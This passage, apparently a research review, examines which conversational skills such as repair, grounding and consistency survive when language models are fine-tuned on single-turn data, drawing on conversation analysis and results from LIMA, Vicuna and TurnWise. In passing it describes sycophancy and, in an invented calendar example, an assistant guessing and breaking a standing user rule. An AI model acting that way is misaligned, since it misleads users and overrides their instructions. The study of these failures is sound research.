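# Which conversational competences survive in models trained only on single turns

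## How conversations stay on track, and how assistants are trained

Conversational competence is the ability to take part in a conversation so that both sides keep understanding each other. It includes asking what someone meant, accepting a correction, remembering what both sides agreed earlier, and moving between topics. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting how it continues. People use them in conversations, where they follow up on answers or complain about them. But much of the training that turns such a model into an assistant pairs one prompt with one reply. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field, that much of the early progress in both training and testing came in this single-turn setting.

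That mismatch raises the empirical question of which conversational skills a model still has if its assistant training contained no conversation. The terms for the training come from machine learning, and those for the skills come mostly from conversation analysis, a field between sociology and linguistics that studies recordings of ordinary talk.

### Turns and common ground

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) lists facts that any account of conversation has to fit. Overwhelmingly, one party talks at a time, and speakers change with little gap or overlap. Nobody settles in advance who will speak when, how long a turn will be, what anyone will say or how long the conversation will last. People work out the order and length of turns as they talk, whereas the rules of a debate fix both beforehand.

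Chat with an assistant falls between the two. The software fixes the order, with the user writing and the assistant answering, but not the content or length. A turn is one message by one party, and an exchange is a user turn plus the assistant turn that answers it. (Some machine-learning papers count a whole exchange as a turn, so their "two-turn" dialogues contain four messages.) In a training example with one prompt and one reply, the conversation always ends after one exchange.

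People in conversation also rely on common ground, which is what both parties take to be mutually known and agreed at a given point. Many theories of discourse assume that a speaker adds to common ground just by uttering a sentence. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that this leaves out the work of making sure the listener has understood. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her, may think she means Diane, or may suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. If neither of them checks, their understandings of the conversation diverge while each assumes that they match.

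Under what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion, speaker and listeners try to reach the mutual belief that the listeners have understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan (1991) note in *Grounding in communication* that understanding can never be perfect, so people aim for enough of it, and that they need more when exchanging a telephone number than when gossiping.

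In this model, every contribution has two phases. One party presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded example, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", he repeats the question, and the partner says "oh" and answers, "only Friday and Monday". The man has succeeded in asking his question only once his partner gives that answer and he doesn't correct it. An answer about Norman's monthly pay would have exposed a misunderstanding, and the two would have had to return to the question.

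Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence of understanding in five grades, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continued attention
- starting on the relevant next contribution, such as an answer
- an acknowledgement ("uh huh")
- a demonstration, such as a paraphrase
- a verbatim repetition

The other party must accept each acceptance in turn, so the exchange could continue forever, but it ends because each round needs weaker evidence than the one before. People also adjust to the medium. In the corpus of British conversation that Clark and Schaefer used, questioners followed up an answer with a token such as "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where the speakers couldn't see each other nod.

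In typed chat, neither side can see the other nod or hear the other's voice. An assistant that just answers is using the second grade of evidence, as people constantly do, but the user can discover a misreading only after the answer, and only if the answer reveals it. Utterances that build or check common ground more openly, such as clarification questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions, are called grounding acts, and researchers can count them in a model's replies.

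### Repair

Repair is the set of practices by which speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In the classic description, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose the word "repair" over "correction" because repair does not depend on error. People search for a name they cannot recall, which does not replace anything they have said. They also change sentences that contained no mistake, as when one speaker begins to say "the bell rang" and changes it to "the doorbell rang", and they let plain errors pass. The stretch of talk that a repair addresses is called the trouble source, and any stretch can become one, even if it contains no error.

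Starting a repair and finishing it are separate jobs, and either party can do either. That gives four types.

| Who initiates | Who completes | Example from recorded talk |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the trouble source | The same speaker | A woman says "this year" and adds "I mean this quarter" |
| The other party | Speaker of the trouble source | Dan has confirmed that Al is here; Roger asks "He is?"; Dan says "Well he was" |
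| Speaker of the trouble source | The other party | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name; the listener supplies "Dan" |
| The other party | The other party | One speaker says "playing around"; the listener changes it to "fooling around" |

Opportunities for repair come in a fixed order. A speaker can repair a turn while producing it or just after it ends, then the listener gets a chance in the next turn, and the first speaker gets another in the turn after that. Nearly all repair starts within these three turns.

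Schegloff and colleagues found that self-correction is far more common than correction by others. They call this a preference, meaning a feature of how talk is organised rather than something people want. Speakers get the first chances to correct themselves and mostly take them. Listeners wait until the turn is over, and often leave a short silence after it. When listeners do step in, they usually point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. For example, a man mentions "that waiter over there", his friend says "Wait-er?", and he replies "Waitress, sorry". The friend plainly knew the right word but did not say it. Listeners who do correct outright tend to soften the correction ("you mean narrow?"). The apparent exception is talk with people who are still learning, such as children.

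In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including one sign language, from 8 families. They found 2,053 cases in which a listener initiated repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The full rate of repair is higher because they didn't count repair initiated by the speaker. Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three basic forms. An open request ("Huh?") signals a problem without saying where it is. A restricted request ("Who?") asks about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer ("She had a boy?") proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

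People choose the most specific form of repair request they can manage. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that a request is an open "Huh?" 39% of the time in untroubled conditions and 78% of the time when there was noise. The request and the fix together are on average no longer than the utterance they repair. These findings don't set a target for assistants, because they come from families and friends talking aloud, often over food or a game, and a model reading typed text doesn't have to deal with noise. The range of request forms and the brevity of repair do carry over.

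Users of assistants often need third-position repair, which Schegloff (1992) analysed in *Repair after Next Turn*. A speaker says something, the listener sees no problem and responds, and the response shows that the listener misunderstood. The first speaker can then fix the original turn. For example, during a hurricane, a press officer in a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She says that she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. He says "Oh" and begins again.

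Such turns typically open with "no", may then reject the wrong reading ("I don't mean X"), and finally redo the original, most often with "I mean" followed by a contrast, a rewording, a more specific version or an explanation. If the other speaker has just apologised or made an excuse, an acceptance ("that's okay") usually follows the "no". Schegloff calls this position the last opportunity that conversation systematically provides for catching a divergence in understanding.

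Researchers on language models sometimes use "third position" more broadly. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, apply it to a user who responds to a model's answer with "Are you sure?" This differs from Schegloff's sense because the user is questioning the assistant's turn, not explaining their own. When a user explains which meeting they meant, an assistant should nearly always take their word for it, because the user knows what they meant. But the user may be wrong about whether a sum is right, and an assistant that changes its answer just because the user doubts it is showing sycophancy, the habit of yielding to a user's view or pressure when the evidence does not support it.

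### The two Sams

An invented exchange illustrates these terms. A user's calendar has meetings with Sam Okafor and Sam Reyes. In turn 1, the user asks the assistant to move "the meeting with Sam" to Thursday and never to book anything before ten. In turn 2, the assistant replies that it has moved the meeting with Sam Okafor to Thursday at eleven. In turn 3, the user writes, "No, I meant Sam Reyes." In turn 4, the assistant apologises, moves Okafor's meeting back to its original time, and moves Reyes's to Thursday at nine.

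The trouble source is the word "Sam" in turn 1. The user had the first chance to repair it, by adding a surname before sending the message, but had only one Sam in mind and so had no reason to. In turn 2, the assistant could have initiated repair with a restricted request ("Which Sam?") or a restricted offer ("Sam Okafor?"). It guessed instead, but it named the Sam it had picked, so the user could reject the choice. If it had written only "Done, Thursday at eleven", the user might not have noticed the misunderstanding until Thursday.

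Turn 3 is third-position repair in the strict sense. The user initiates the repair with "no" and performs it in the rest of the turn. Because the user is fixing their own turn 1, this is self-initiated self-repair. In turn 4 the assistant accepts the repair but breaks the ten o'clock rule. Nobody had misunderstood that rule. The booking in turn 2 respected it and the user accepted this without comment, so the rule was part of the common ground by any ordinary test. If the user now protests about nine o'clock, turn 5 will be other-initiated repair, because the trouble source is in the assistant's turn.

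So the assistant failed to ask, accepted a correction, and failed to stay consistent. These three skills matter most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A system that acts on a guess, resists correction, or stops following a standing restriction does things its user did not want, even though each reply can look competent.

### Whether a model can repair anything

Some would object to describing software in these terms. Clark and Schaefer compare a contribution to a handshake, which Ann cannot perform alone or by pumping the hand of an unconscious Bob. Lachenmaier and colleagues likewise describe repair as something that the partners construct together. If that is right, a model cannot be credited with "repair" on its own. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, says more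 bluntly that an AI agent that writes or alters messages on people's behalf has "no capacity to notice its own misreading".

Conversation analysts never relied on access to minds. Their notion of preference concerns the order and form of turns. Schegloff points out that a reply shows how its speaker took the previous turn, mostly as a by-product of answering or agreeing, and that the other party works from what the reply shows. An analyst can do the same with a transcript, checking whether an assistant's turn 2 contains a question about Sam, and whether its turn 4 has Reyes or Okafor, and nine o'clock or eleven. The analyst can record what a model does in each position without claiming that it understands.

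Describing systems this way also shows differences that a single verdict would hide. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet et al., 2025) reports that conversational agents mainly handle repair when the agent asks the user to repeat something or the user rewords their own request, but struggle when the user signals trouble with something the agent said.

The reply is stronger for repair than for common ground, because repair consists of observable moves, whereas the grounding criterion refers to mutual belief. Counting clarification questions and other grounding acts can show how often and where a model produces them, but it cannot establish that the model believes anything. Abbaschian's claim, read as a prediction about behaviour, can be tested in the same way, by giving a model an ambiguous request and checking whether it flags the ambiguity.

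### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages, and "single-turn" means something different at each.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Much of that text records people talking to each other, in forum threads, interviews and scripts. To predict it well, a model has to predict answers to questions, and also replies such as "what do you mean?" and "no, I meant the other one". Every large model has therefore been trained on some dialogue, and "trained only on single turns" can describe only the training that comes after pretraining. However, *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that the site's users widely initiate repairs but often leave them uncompleted. Such threads would give a model many examples of problems being pointed out, but fewer of them being resolved.

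The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. In single-turn data, each example has one user prompt and one reply, with no earlier exchange. The reply can be a clarification question, such as "Which Sam?", but the example ends before the user answers, so it doesn't show the answer being used. Such data also has no third position, since there is no earlier reply for the user to correct or the assistant to contradict.

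Preference optimisation usually follows. Raters, or another model, compare replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Two common algorithms are PPO, which trains the model to raise the score that a separate reward model gives each reply, and DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning that rewards the model when a program verifies its final answer, for example to a mathematics problem. In the simplest version, the model gets one attempt at a fully stated problem and earns no reward for asking a question back.

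In these later stages, the data, the reward, or both can be single-turn. Let $x_t$ be the user's turn in exchange $t$, $y_t$ the assistant's reply, and $h_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t)$ everything before that reply. In single-turn data, $t$ is always 1. A single-turn reward, $r(h_t, y_t)$, scores one reply without taking into account what happens afterwards, even if $h_t$ covers many exchanges. With a reward for the whole conversation, $R(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_T, y_T)$, a reply could also gain or lose credit for what it led to.

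In practice, preference data often contain multi-turn conversations but compare only single replies. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took a real user's prompt and added invented earlier exchanges before it, making a conversation of two to eight user turns. They then paired a stronger model's reply to the last message with a weaker model's.

In the example of the two Sams, a single-turn reward on turn 4 can penalize the nine o'clock booking because the rater sees the rule against it in the history. Single-turn rewards applied to dialogues can therefore, in principle, train a model both to accept corrections and to stay consistent. Training it to ask clarifying questions is harder. A rater who looks only at turn 2 compares a tidy confirmation with a question that leaves the job undone. A careful rater who notices the second Sam may prefer the question, but the consequences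 of guessing appear in turn 3, and a single-turn reward on turn 2 does not depend on turn 3. With single-turn data, this training can happen only at turn 2.

### What open training mixtures contain

Leading developers do not publish most of the data they use after pretraining, so firm counts come from open collections. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label the examples in two of the largest open mixtures for supervised fine-tuning. Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 0.94 million examples, 95% of them single-turn. SmolTalk, from Hugging Face, has 1.04 million, 70% of them multi-turn.

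The gap reflects the teams' different goals. Tulu's makers aimed at reasoning and instruction following, and 36% of their mixture is mathematics, almost none of it in dialogue form. SmolTalk's makers wanted small models that converse well, and drew much of their dialogue from a synthetic collection. Djuhera and colleagues also noticed that poorly written prompts mostly came with poorer replies in single-turn examples, while replies in multi-turn examples were often good even when the prompt was poor, because later turns tended to clear up the ambiguity. Clearing up ambiguity in this way is a form of repair, and fine-tuning data made up only of single-turn examples contains none of it.

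SmolTalk is an open mixture that is not mostly single-turn, but mostly single-turn mixtures like Tulu's seem to be more common. Graf and colleagues describe open recipes, including the one for the Allen Institute's later Olmo 3 models, as primarily single-turn. They add that developers who do include dialogue have not systematically considered what it contributes to conversational ability.

Even Tulu's training data includes some dialogue, since five per cent of 0.94 million is about 47,000 dialogues. Researchers mostly have to create a model on purpose if they want one that has had no dialogue since pretraining, and the direct evidence on what single-turn training does comes from experiments that compare the same model trained with and without dialogue. Tests of finished assistants are far more common, but their evidence is indirect. When a commercial assistant guesses at Sam, the cause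 might be its data, its reward, its developer's instructions or something else, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

### Three senses of "survive"

A skill can be said to survive single-turn training in three senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

It may appear unprompted. Faced with two Sams, the assistant asks which one, though nobody told it to ask about ambiguous requests.

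An assistant may be able to ask about ambiguous requests but not do so. It then guesses by default, but asks once its instructions mention ambiguity, or after a little extra training on examples of asking. A skill that is this easy to bring out was probably learnt in pretraining and then left unused. If the skill is still missing after a good deal of further training, the model may never have had it. An unused skill may need only a sentence in the instructions, which is much less work than teaching a missing one.

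Survival can also mean that a competence holds up under pressure and in long conversations. The test is whether the assistant still applies the ten o'clock rule to bookings forty messages later, or keeps to a correct answer when the user pushes back a third time. An assistant could ask "Which Sam?" every time in a two-message test and still break the ten o'clock rule late in a long conversation by booking a meeting for nine.

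## Whether models trained on single turns can hold a conversation at all

An assistant has to treat each new message as part of the same conversation before it can ask which Sam the user meant or follow a rule for forty messages. When a user writes "make it shorter", for example, it should shorten its own last reply. Assistant training that consists only of single prompts and replies contains no examples of this, because there is never an earlier reply to shorten.

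There is a good argument that a model fine-tuned only on single turns can still hold a conversation. Pretraining teaches it to converse, because a model cannot predict recorded conversations well without keeping track of who said what. Fine-tuning on single replies then selects an assistant's manner from those the model can imitate, and leaves its ability to converse intact. If both claims are true, the model can still manage basic conversation after single-turn training.

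*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the general form of this argument the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users.

A model trained on single turns could fail at conversation for either of two reasons. Pretraining might make it good at continuing other people's threads but poor at keeping up one side of a conversation, or fine-tuning might teach it an unintended rule, such as that a reply never depends on anything before the latest message. Experiments could tell these apart. If the base model (the model as pretraining leaves it) lacks the ability, a handful of dialogues should not be enough to produce it. If fine-tuning suppresses the ability, the base model with a suitable prompt should converse better than its fine-tuned version.

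### Base models with a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) provides the simplest test of the claim about pretraining, because it involves no fine-tuning. Its method, URIAL, puts a short instruction and a few example questions and answers before the user's question, and a base model continues the text. For a longer chat, the software adds the conversation so far as further examples. The paper presents a case study of such a chat and suggests that the conversational ability of finished assistants may come largely from their base models. One case study can show that a base model is able to chat, but not how often it goes wrong.

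Researchers mostly tested this with MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, it must find the value of a function at 2, then the $x$ at which the function is zero. GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10, and the usual score is the average of all 160 grades.

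GPT-4 is a reasonable judge of second replies. When Zheng and colleagues had it compare two assistants' second replies, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. Many of the follow-up questions make no sense without the first exchange, so the second-turn grade is a crude test of basic conversation.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that base models with a URIAL prompt had first-turn scores competitive with those of their instruction-tuned versions, though usually a little lower, but their second-turn scores were significantly worse. The paper suggests this is because none of the examples in the prompt has more than one exchange. So a base model can converse to some extent, but single-turn examples don't bring out all of that ability, even when they are only in the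 prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged.

### LIMA's ten conversations

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote the other 250 themselves or took them from an existing collection of tasks. Few training sets are more purely single-turn. From Stack Exchange they used only questions whose titles made sense on their own, and they removed answers that mentioned other answers or used the first person.

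The researchers then held ten live conversations with the resulting model, LIMA, and graded each reply as a fail, a pass or excellent. They found it "surprisingly coherent", and it referred back to earlier turns. But in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges.

One published conversation shows both halves of this result. The user asks LIMA to imagine being a scientist with a new time machine, and it chooses to watch the Apollo 11 landing. Asked to "turn it into a fictional essay", the model correctly takes "it" to mean this answer, but copies most of the answer and adds a muddled paragraph about the machine's limits. It gives the essay a fitting title. When the user complains that the landing itself is missing, the model adds it, but again repeats its opening first. The new scene has Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong,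 although a few lines earlier the essay still mentions Armstrong's "famous first step". The model correctly identified what the user was referring to every time, but had trouble doing something new with its earlier text and keeping the new text consistent with the old.

Over the ten conversations, 15 of LIMA's 42 replies were fails (36%) and 19 were excellent (45%). Zhou and colleagues graded LIMA's answers to 50 single prompts on the same scale, and 12% were fails and 50% were excellent. The failure rate was three times as high in conversation, while excellent replies were almost as common. Ten of the 42 replies were the first in their conversation and had nothing earlier to refer back to, so the failure rate on later replies was probably higher than 36%.

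Next they added 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples and fine-tuned the base model again from the start. They wrote ten of the dialogues themselves and adapted the other twenty from comment threads on Stack Exchange. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, excellent replies rose to 76.1% and only 1 reply in 46 failed. When whole conversations were compared, the new model was significantly better in seven and tied in three.

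A model is unlikely to learn conversation from nothing in 30 dialogues, so LIMA's improvement is good evidence that pretraining had already taught most of it, as Zhou and colleagues also concluded. Another of their experiments suggests that the problem was not limited to dialogue. LIMA was also unreliable when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a product page with set headings, and six extra training examples greatly improved that too. The model then wrote a well-organised marketing plan, although its training data contained no marketing plans.

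The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Each model had only ten conversations, and because these were live, the user's later messages depended on the model's replies, so the two models shared only the opening prompts. The experiment is also from 2023, and LLaMA 65B was far weaker than current models.

Training on thirty dialogues improved the model but did not fix everything. The improved model wrote a story about visiting ancient Egypt and titled it "Ancient Astronauts". When the user objected that the story had nothing to do with astronauts or aliens, the model agreed, but then explained why the title was apt anyway and never offered another.

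### Vicuna with and without follow-ups

LIMA's baseline was trained on only 1,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues tried much more single-turn data, and their result seems to contradict LIMA's. They made the Vicuna models by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. They trained one 7-billion-parameter version on the full conversations, which averaged 2.9 exchanges, and another, labelled "single", on only the first exchange of each.

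| Model | Training tokens | Exchanges per example | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | – | – | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, single | 184 million | 1.0 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all | 370 million | 2.9 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected | 4.8 million | 4.0 | 5.95 |

Neither removing every follow-up nor training on a "selected" set of 3,000 good, long conversations made a visible difference to the average score. If that score is a fair measure of conversational ability, enough single-turn data brings out as much of that ability as dialogue does.

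There are two reasons to doubt that. The paper gives no separate second-turn scores for these versions, so the "single" model could have been better on first questions and worse on follow-ups. It also trained on longer replies, averaging 473 tokens (word fragments) against 373, and Zheng and colleagues found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, although GPT-4 did so much less than the other two judges they tested.

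The "single" data may also include exchanges from the middle of conversations. After cleaning, the researchers had 125,000 conversations, and they cut the long ones into segments that fitted the model's memory. Both the "all" and the "single" sets contain 257,000 examples, so the researchers probably took the first exchange from each segment, not just from each conversation. If so, many "single" prompts referred to things in earlier exchanges that had been cut off. These examples still contain no earlier exchange, but they depend on missing context, while LIMA's questions were carefully self-contained.

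### Second-turn scores on their own

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, reported the two turns separately. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, on LIMA's examples and another on Alpaca, a set of about 56,000 single prompts with replies by GPT-4. They compared these with the base model, with and without a URIAL prompt, and with the chat model Meta made from the same base.

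| Version of Llama 2 | 7B, first turn | 7B, second turn | 70B, first turn | 70B, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.75 | 1.74 | 4.05 | 2.88 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.39 | 2.31 | 6.34 | 4.34 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 4.10 | 2.61 | 5.85 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 5.45 | 2.59 | 6.64 | 3.03 |
| Meta's chat model | 6.54 | 4.88 | 6.65 | 5.98 |

The large Alpaca model did as well as Meta's chat model on first questions. On follow-ups it scored about half as much, barely more than the base model with no prompt. Its average score of 4.83 doesn't show this drop. The follow-ups are somewhat harder, but Meta's model fell by only 0.7 points on them, so difficulty can't explain Alpaca's fall of 3.6.

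The comparison with Meta's model is only indirect evidence about dialogue, since Meta's model also had far more training, including reinforcement learning from human preferences. The comparison with the prompted base model is more informative. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 4.34 on follow-ups with a URIAL prompt, and 4.91 with a variant whose example answers came from GPT-4. Both fine-tuned versions did worse, which suggests that fine-tuning on single turns suppressed some of the base model's conversational ability, contrary to the claim that such training leaves it intact.

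The evidence for suppression is limited, though. At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned versions did slightly better than the prompted one on follow-ups, and at 13 billion they did almost equally well. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, and full fine-tuning might give different results. In addition, a URIAL prompt contains several questions and answers in a row, so a follow-up continues the pattern in the prompt, while single-turn fine-tuning data has no examples of anything after the first reply.

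These results also put a rough limit on what could be hidden in Vicuna's average. The 7B Alpaca model lost 2.86 points between the two turns. If the "single" Vicuna had lost as much and still averaged 6.04, its first-turn score would have been

$$6.04 + \frac{2.86}{2} = 7.47,$$

which is well above the first-turn score of every Llama 2 model that Huang and colleagues tested, including Meta's chat models. The two papers' scores may not be strictly comparable, but a collapse on that scale is unlikely. Single-turn data can evidently leave a model with quite different amounts of conversational ability. The length of the replies, the number of examples and the kind of prompt could all matter, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

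### TurnWise: the same question with and without a conversation

Another weakness of MT-Bench is that its follow-up questions differ from its first questions. A low second-turn score might mean that the model is bad at conversation, or that it is bad at a specific task, such as starting every sentence with the letter A. In *TURNWISE*, published in March 2026, Graf and colleagues addressed this by asking the same question twice.

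The final prompts came from AlpacaEval, a standard single-turn test, and a model generated earlier user turns on related topics. For instance, a question about memorable plays in sports history comes before a prompt to describe the winning play of a championship game as a sports commentator. Conversations have up to eight user turns. A version of GPT-4 supplied the earlier assistant turns, so every model under test gets the same history. Each user turn makes sense alone, so the last prompt can be answered equally well with or without the earlier turns.

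The test gives two scores, both from GPT-4.1 acting as judge:

- The self-comparison score is how often the judge prefers the model's reply at the end of the conversation to the same model's reply to the bare prompt. Below 50%, the conversation is making replies worse.
- The absolute score is how often the judge prefers the model's reply at the end of the conversation to GPT-4's reply to the bare prompt, with a correction for length. Subtracting the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score, which uses the same GPT-4 replies, gives the gap between conversation and single prompts.

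Graf and colleagues compared how ten models performed in conversation with how the same models performed outside it. Most finished assistants did worse in conversation, scoring below 50% against themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 36.5%. Only Qwen 3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better in conversation, at 53.2%. These results are only indirect evidence about training.

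The direct evidence comes from Olmo 3 7B, a model whose training data is public. Graf and colleagues took its supervised fine-tuned version and trained it further on synthetic conversations. Some came from their own pipeline, which puts invented user turns before a real prompt. Others came from "self-talk", in which a language model also plays the user and amends its instructions, asks for clarification or builds on an answer. In separate runs, they added synthetic conversations to the preference optimisation (DPO) data. They also tested the models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows verifiable instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

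| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Self-comparison | Absolute | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + the same 10,000, cut to one exchange | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| DPO, single-turn data only | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
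| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + the same 10,000, cut to one exchange | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

At first sight, the gains from stacked conversations are strong evidence that dialogue data matters. After 10,000 of them, the fine-tuned model's self-comparison score rose from 30.1 to 42.9, its absolute score more than doubled, and the gap between conversation and single prompts shrank from 13.9 points to 1.0. In preference optimisation, 20,000 conversations raised the self-comparison score from 35.0 to 44.2, even though such conversations can make up less than 5% of the preference data. Scores improved at every conversation length and fell less steeply as conversations grew longer.

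However, the original model, which scored 30.1, was trained on some conversations, as part of a mostly single-turn fine-tuning mixture. The DPO baseline used only single-turn preference data, but that baseline had also been trained on the same mixture.

Graf and colleagues also tested the new conversations cut down to one exchange, and the results weaken the case for dialogue. With no follow-ups in the added data, the self-comparison score after fine-tuning still rose from 30.1 to 40.2, which is 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained with the full conversations. So most of the improvement on this measure came from adding more chat data of any kind. In preference optimisation, the single exchanges gave 3.9 of the 5.9 points gained with the full conversations.

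The rest may well be due to dialogue. Fine-tuning on conversations cut to two exchanges instead of one gave a score of 43.5, slightly better than fine-tuning on full conversations. Single exchanges also did clearly less to close the gap between the absolute score and AlpacaEval. Fine-tuning on them reduced the gap from 13.9 points to 8.6, while fine-tuning on full conversations reduced it to 4.9. Preference optimisation on single exchanges widened the gap from 5.4 points to 11.5, because it made the model better at single prompts and hardly changed its replies in conversation.

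Graf and colleagues are therefore right that extra chat data cannot account for the whole improvement. But their claim that multi-turn data is "vital" is stronger than these numbers support, especially since each result comes from a single run. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of a two-point difference is chance.

The cut-down data also helps to explain the losses that came with the improvement. Fine-tuning on 10,000 stacked conversations lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 4.6 points and on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, by 5.3. Fine-tuning on the single exchanges lowered them by 8.3 and 7.0 points, so dialogue as such was not the cause. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is sensitive to the quality of the model that wrote the synthetic replies. Another possible cause is that they fine-tuned on the new data alone, whereas in preference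 optimisation, where the losses were negligible, they mixed it into the full original data.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Training on dialogue data makes no difference to Vicuna's average MT-Bench score. TurnWise compares a model's replies in conversation with its own single-turn replies, and reports that a model trained mostly on single turns gives the worse reply in conversation about 70% of the time. This can be consistent with the Vicuna result, which compares scores between models.

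Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let $d$ be the quality of a model's reply in conversation minus the quality of its reply to the same prompt alone. A difference between average grades estimates the mean of $d$. A paired comparison estimates how often $d$ is above zero, and ignores its size. Suppose that the conversation makes a reply 0.1 points worse in 70% of cases and 0.1 points better in the other 30%. The win rate is 30%, which looks dreadful, while the average falls by

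$$0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.04$$

points out of 10, which nobody would notice. The opposite can happen too. If a conversation slightly improves nine replies in ten and ruins the tenth, the win rate is 90%, but the average falls and users will remember the tenth reply. LIMA's failures were closer to this pattern, since excellent replies remained common and outright failures multiplied.

The tests also measure different abilities. An assistant that ignored everything except the latest message would fail on MT-Bench as soon as a user asked it to rewrite its previous response. On TurnWise, where every prompt makes sense alone, the same assistant would reply equally well with and without the conversation and score about 50%, better than GPT-5.2. A TurnWise score of 30% therefore shows that the earlier turns affect the reply, mostly for the worse, not that the model cannot use them.

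TurnWise is a good test of whether earlier turns make a model's answers worse, but it can't show whether the model can refer back to them. MT-Bench tests that ability, but only over two exchanges, and only if researchers report the second-turn score separately. Neither benchmark covers requests that a user gives in pieces, where models' performance drops much more.

Unlike the absolute score, the self-comparison score does not correct for length. If a model simply writes shorter replies in the middle of a conversation, a judge that favors long answers will mark it down. This could also partly explain why 10,000 single exchanges helped so much, if they taught the model to write longer replies everywhere.

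### Reasoning that stops after the first reply

The experiments so far concern models that answer directly. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them to do this on isolated problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one influential such method. For each question, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers from the model and, in mathematics, coding and logic, rewarded them by fixed rules.

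The report has little evidence on how this affects conversation. The limitations section of its January 2026 revision covers structured output, tool use, wasted reasoning, mixing of languages, sensitivity to prompts and software engineering, but not multi-turn conversation. The report did find that putting worked examples before a question consistently made the model's results worse. Such a prompt slightly resembles a conversation with earlier exchanges, but the report doesn't test whether this problem is related to any difficulty with conversation. Some evidence from elsewhere is encouraging. For example, *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a small model trained with single-turn reinforcement learning did about as well over eight attempts at a problem as one trained on repeated attempts.

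The clearest failure appears in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. In an earlier project to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the company's researchers had noticed that a base model trained only on single-turn reasoning data did not reason properly in multi-turn conversations. They met a similar problem with SmolLM3, which is meant to switch between reasoning and direct answers when the user includes the flag "/think" or "/no_think".

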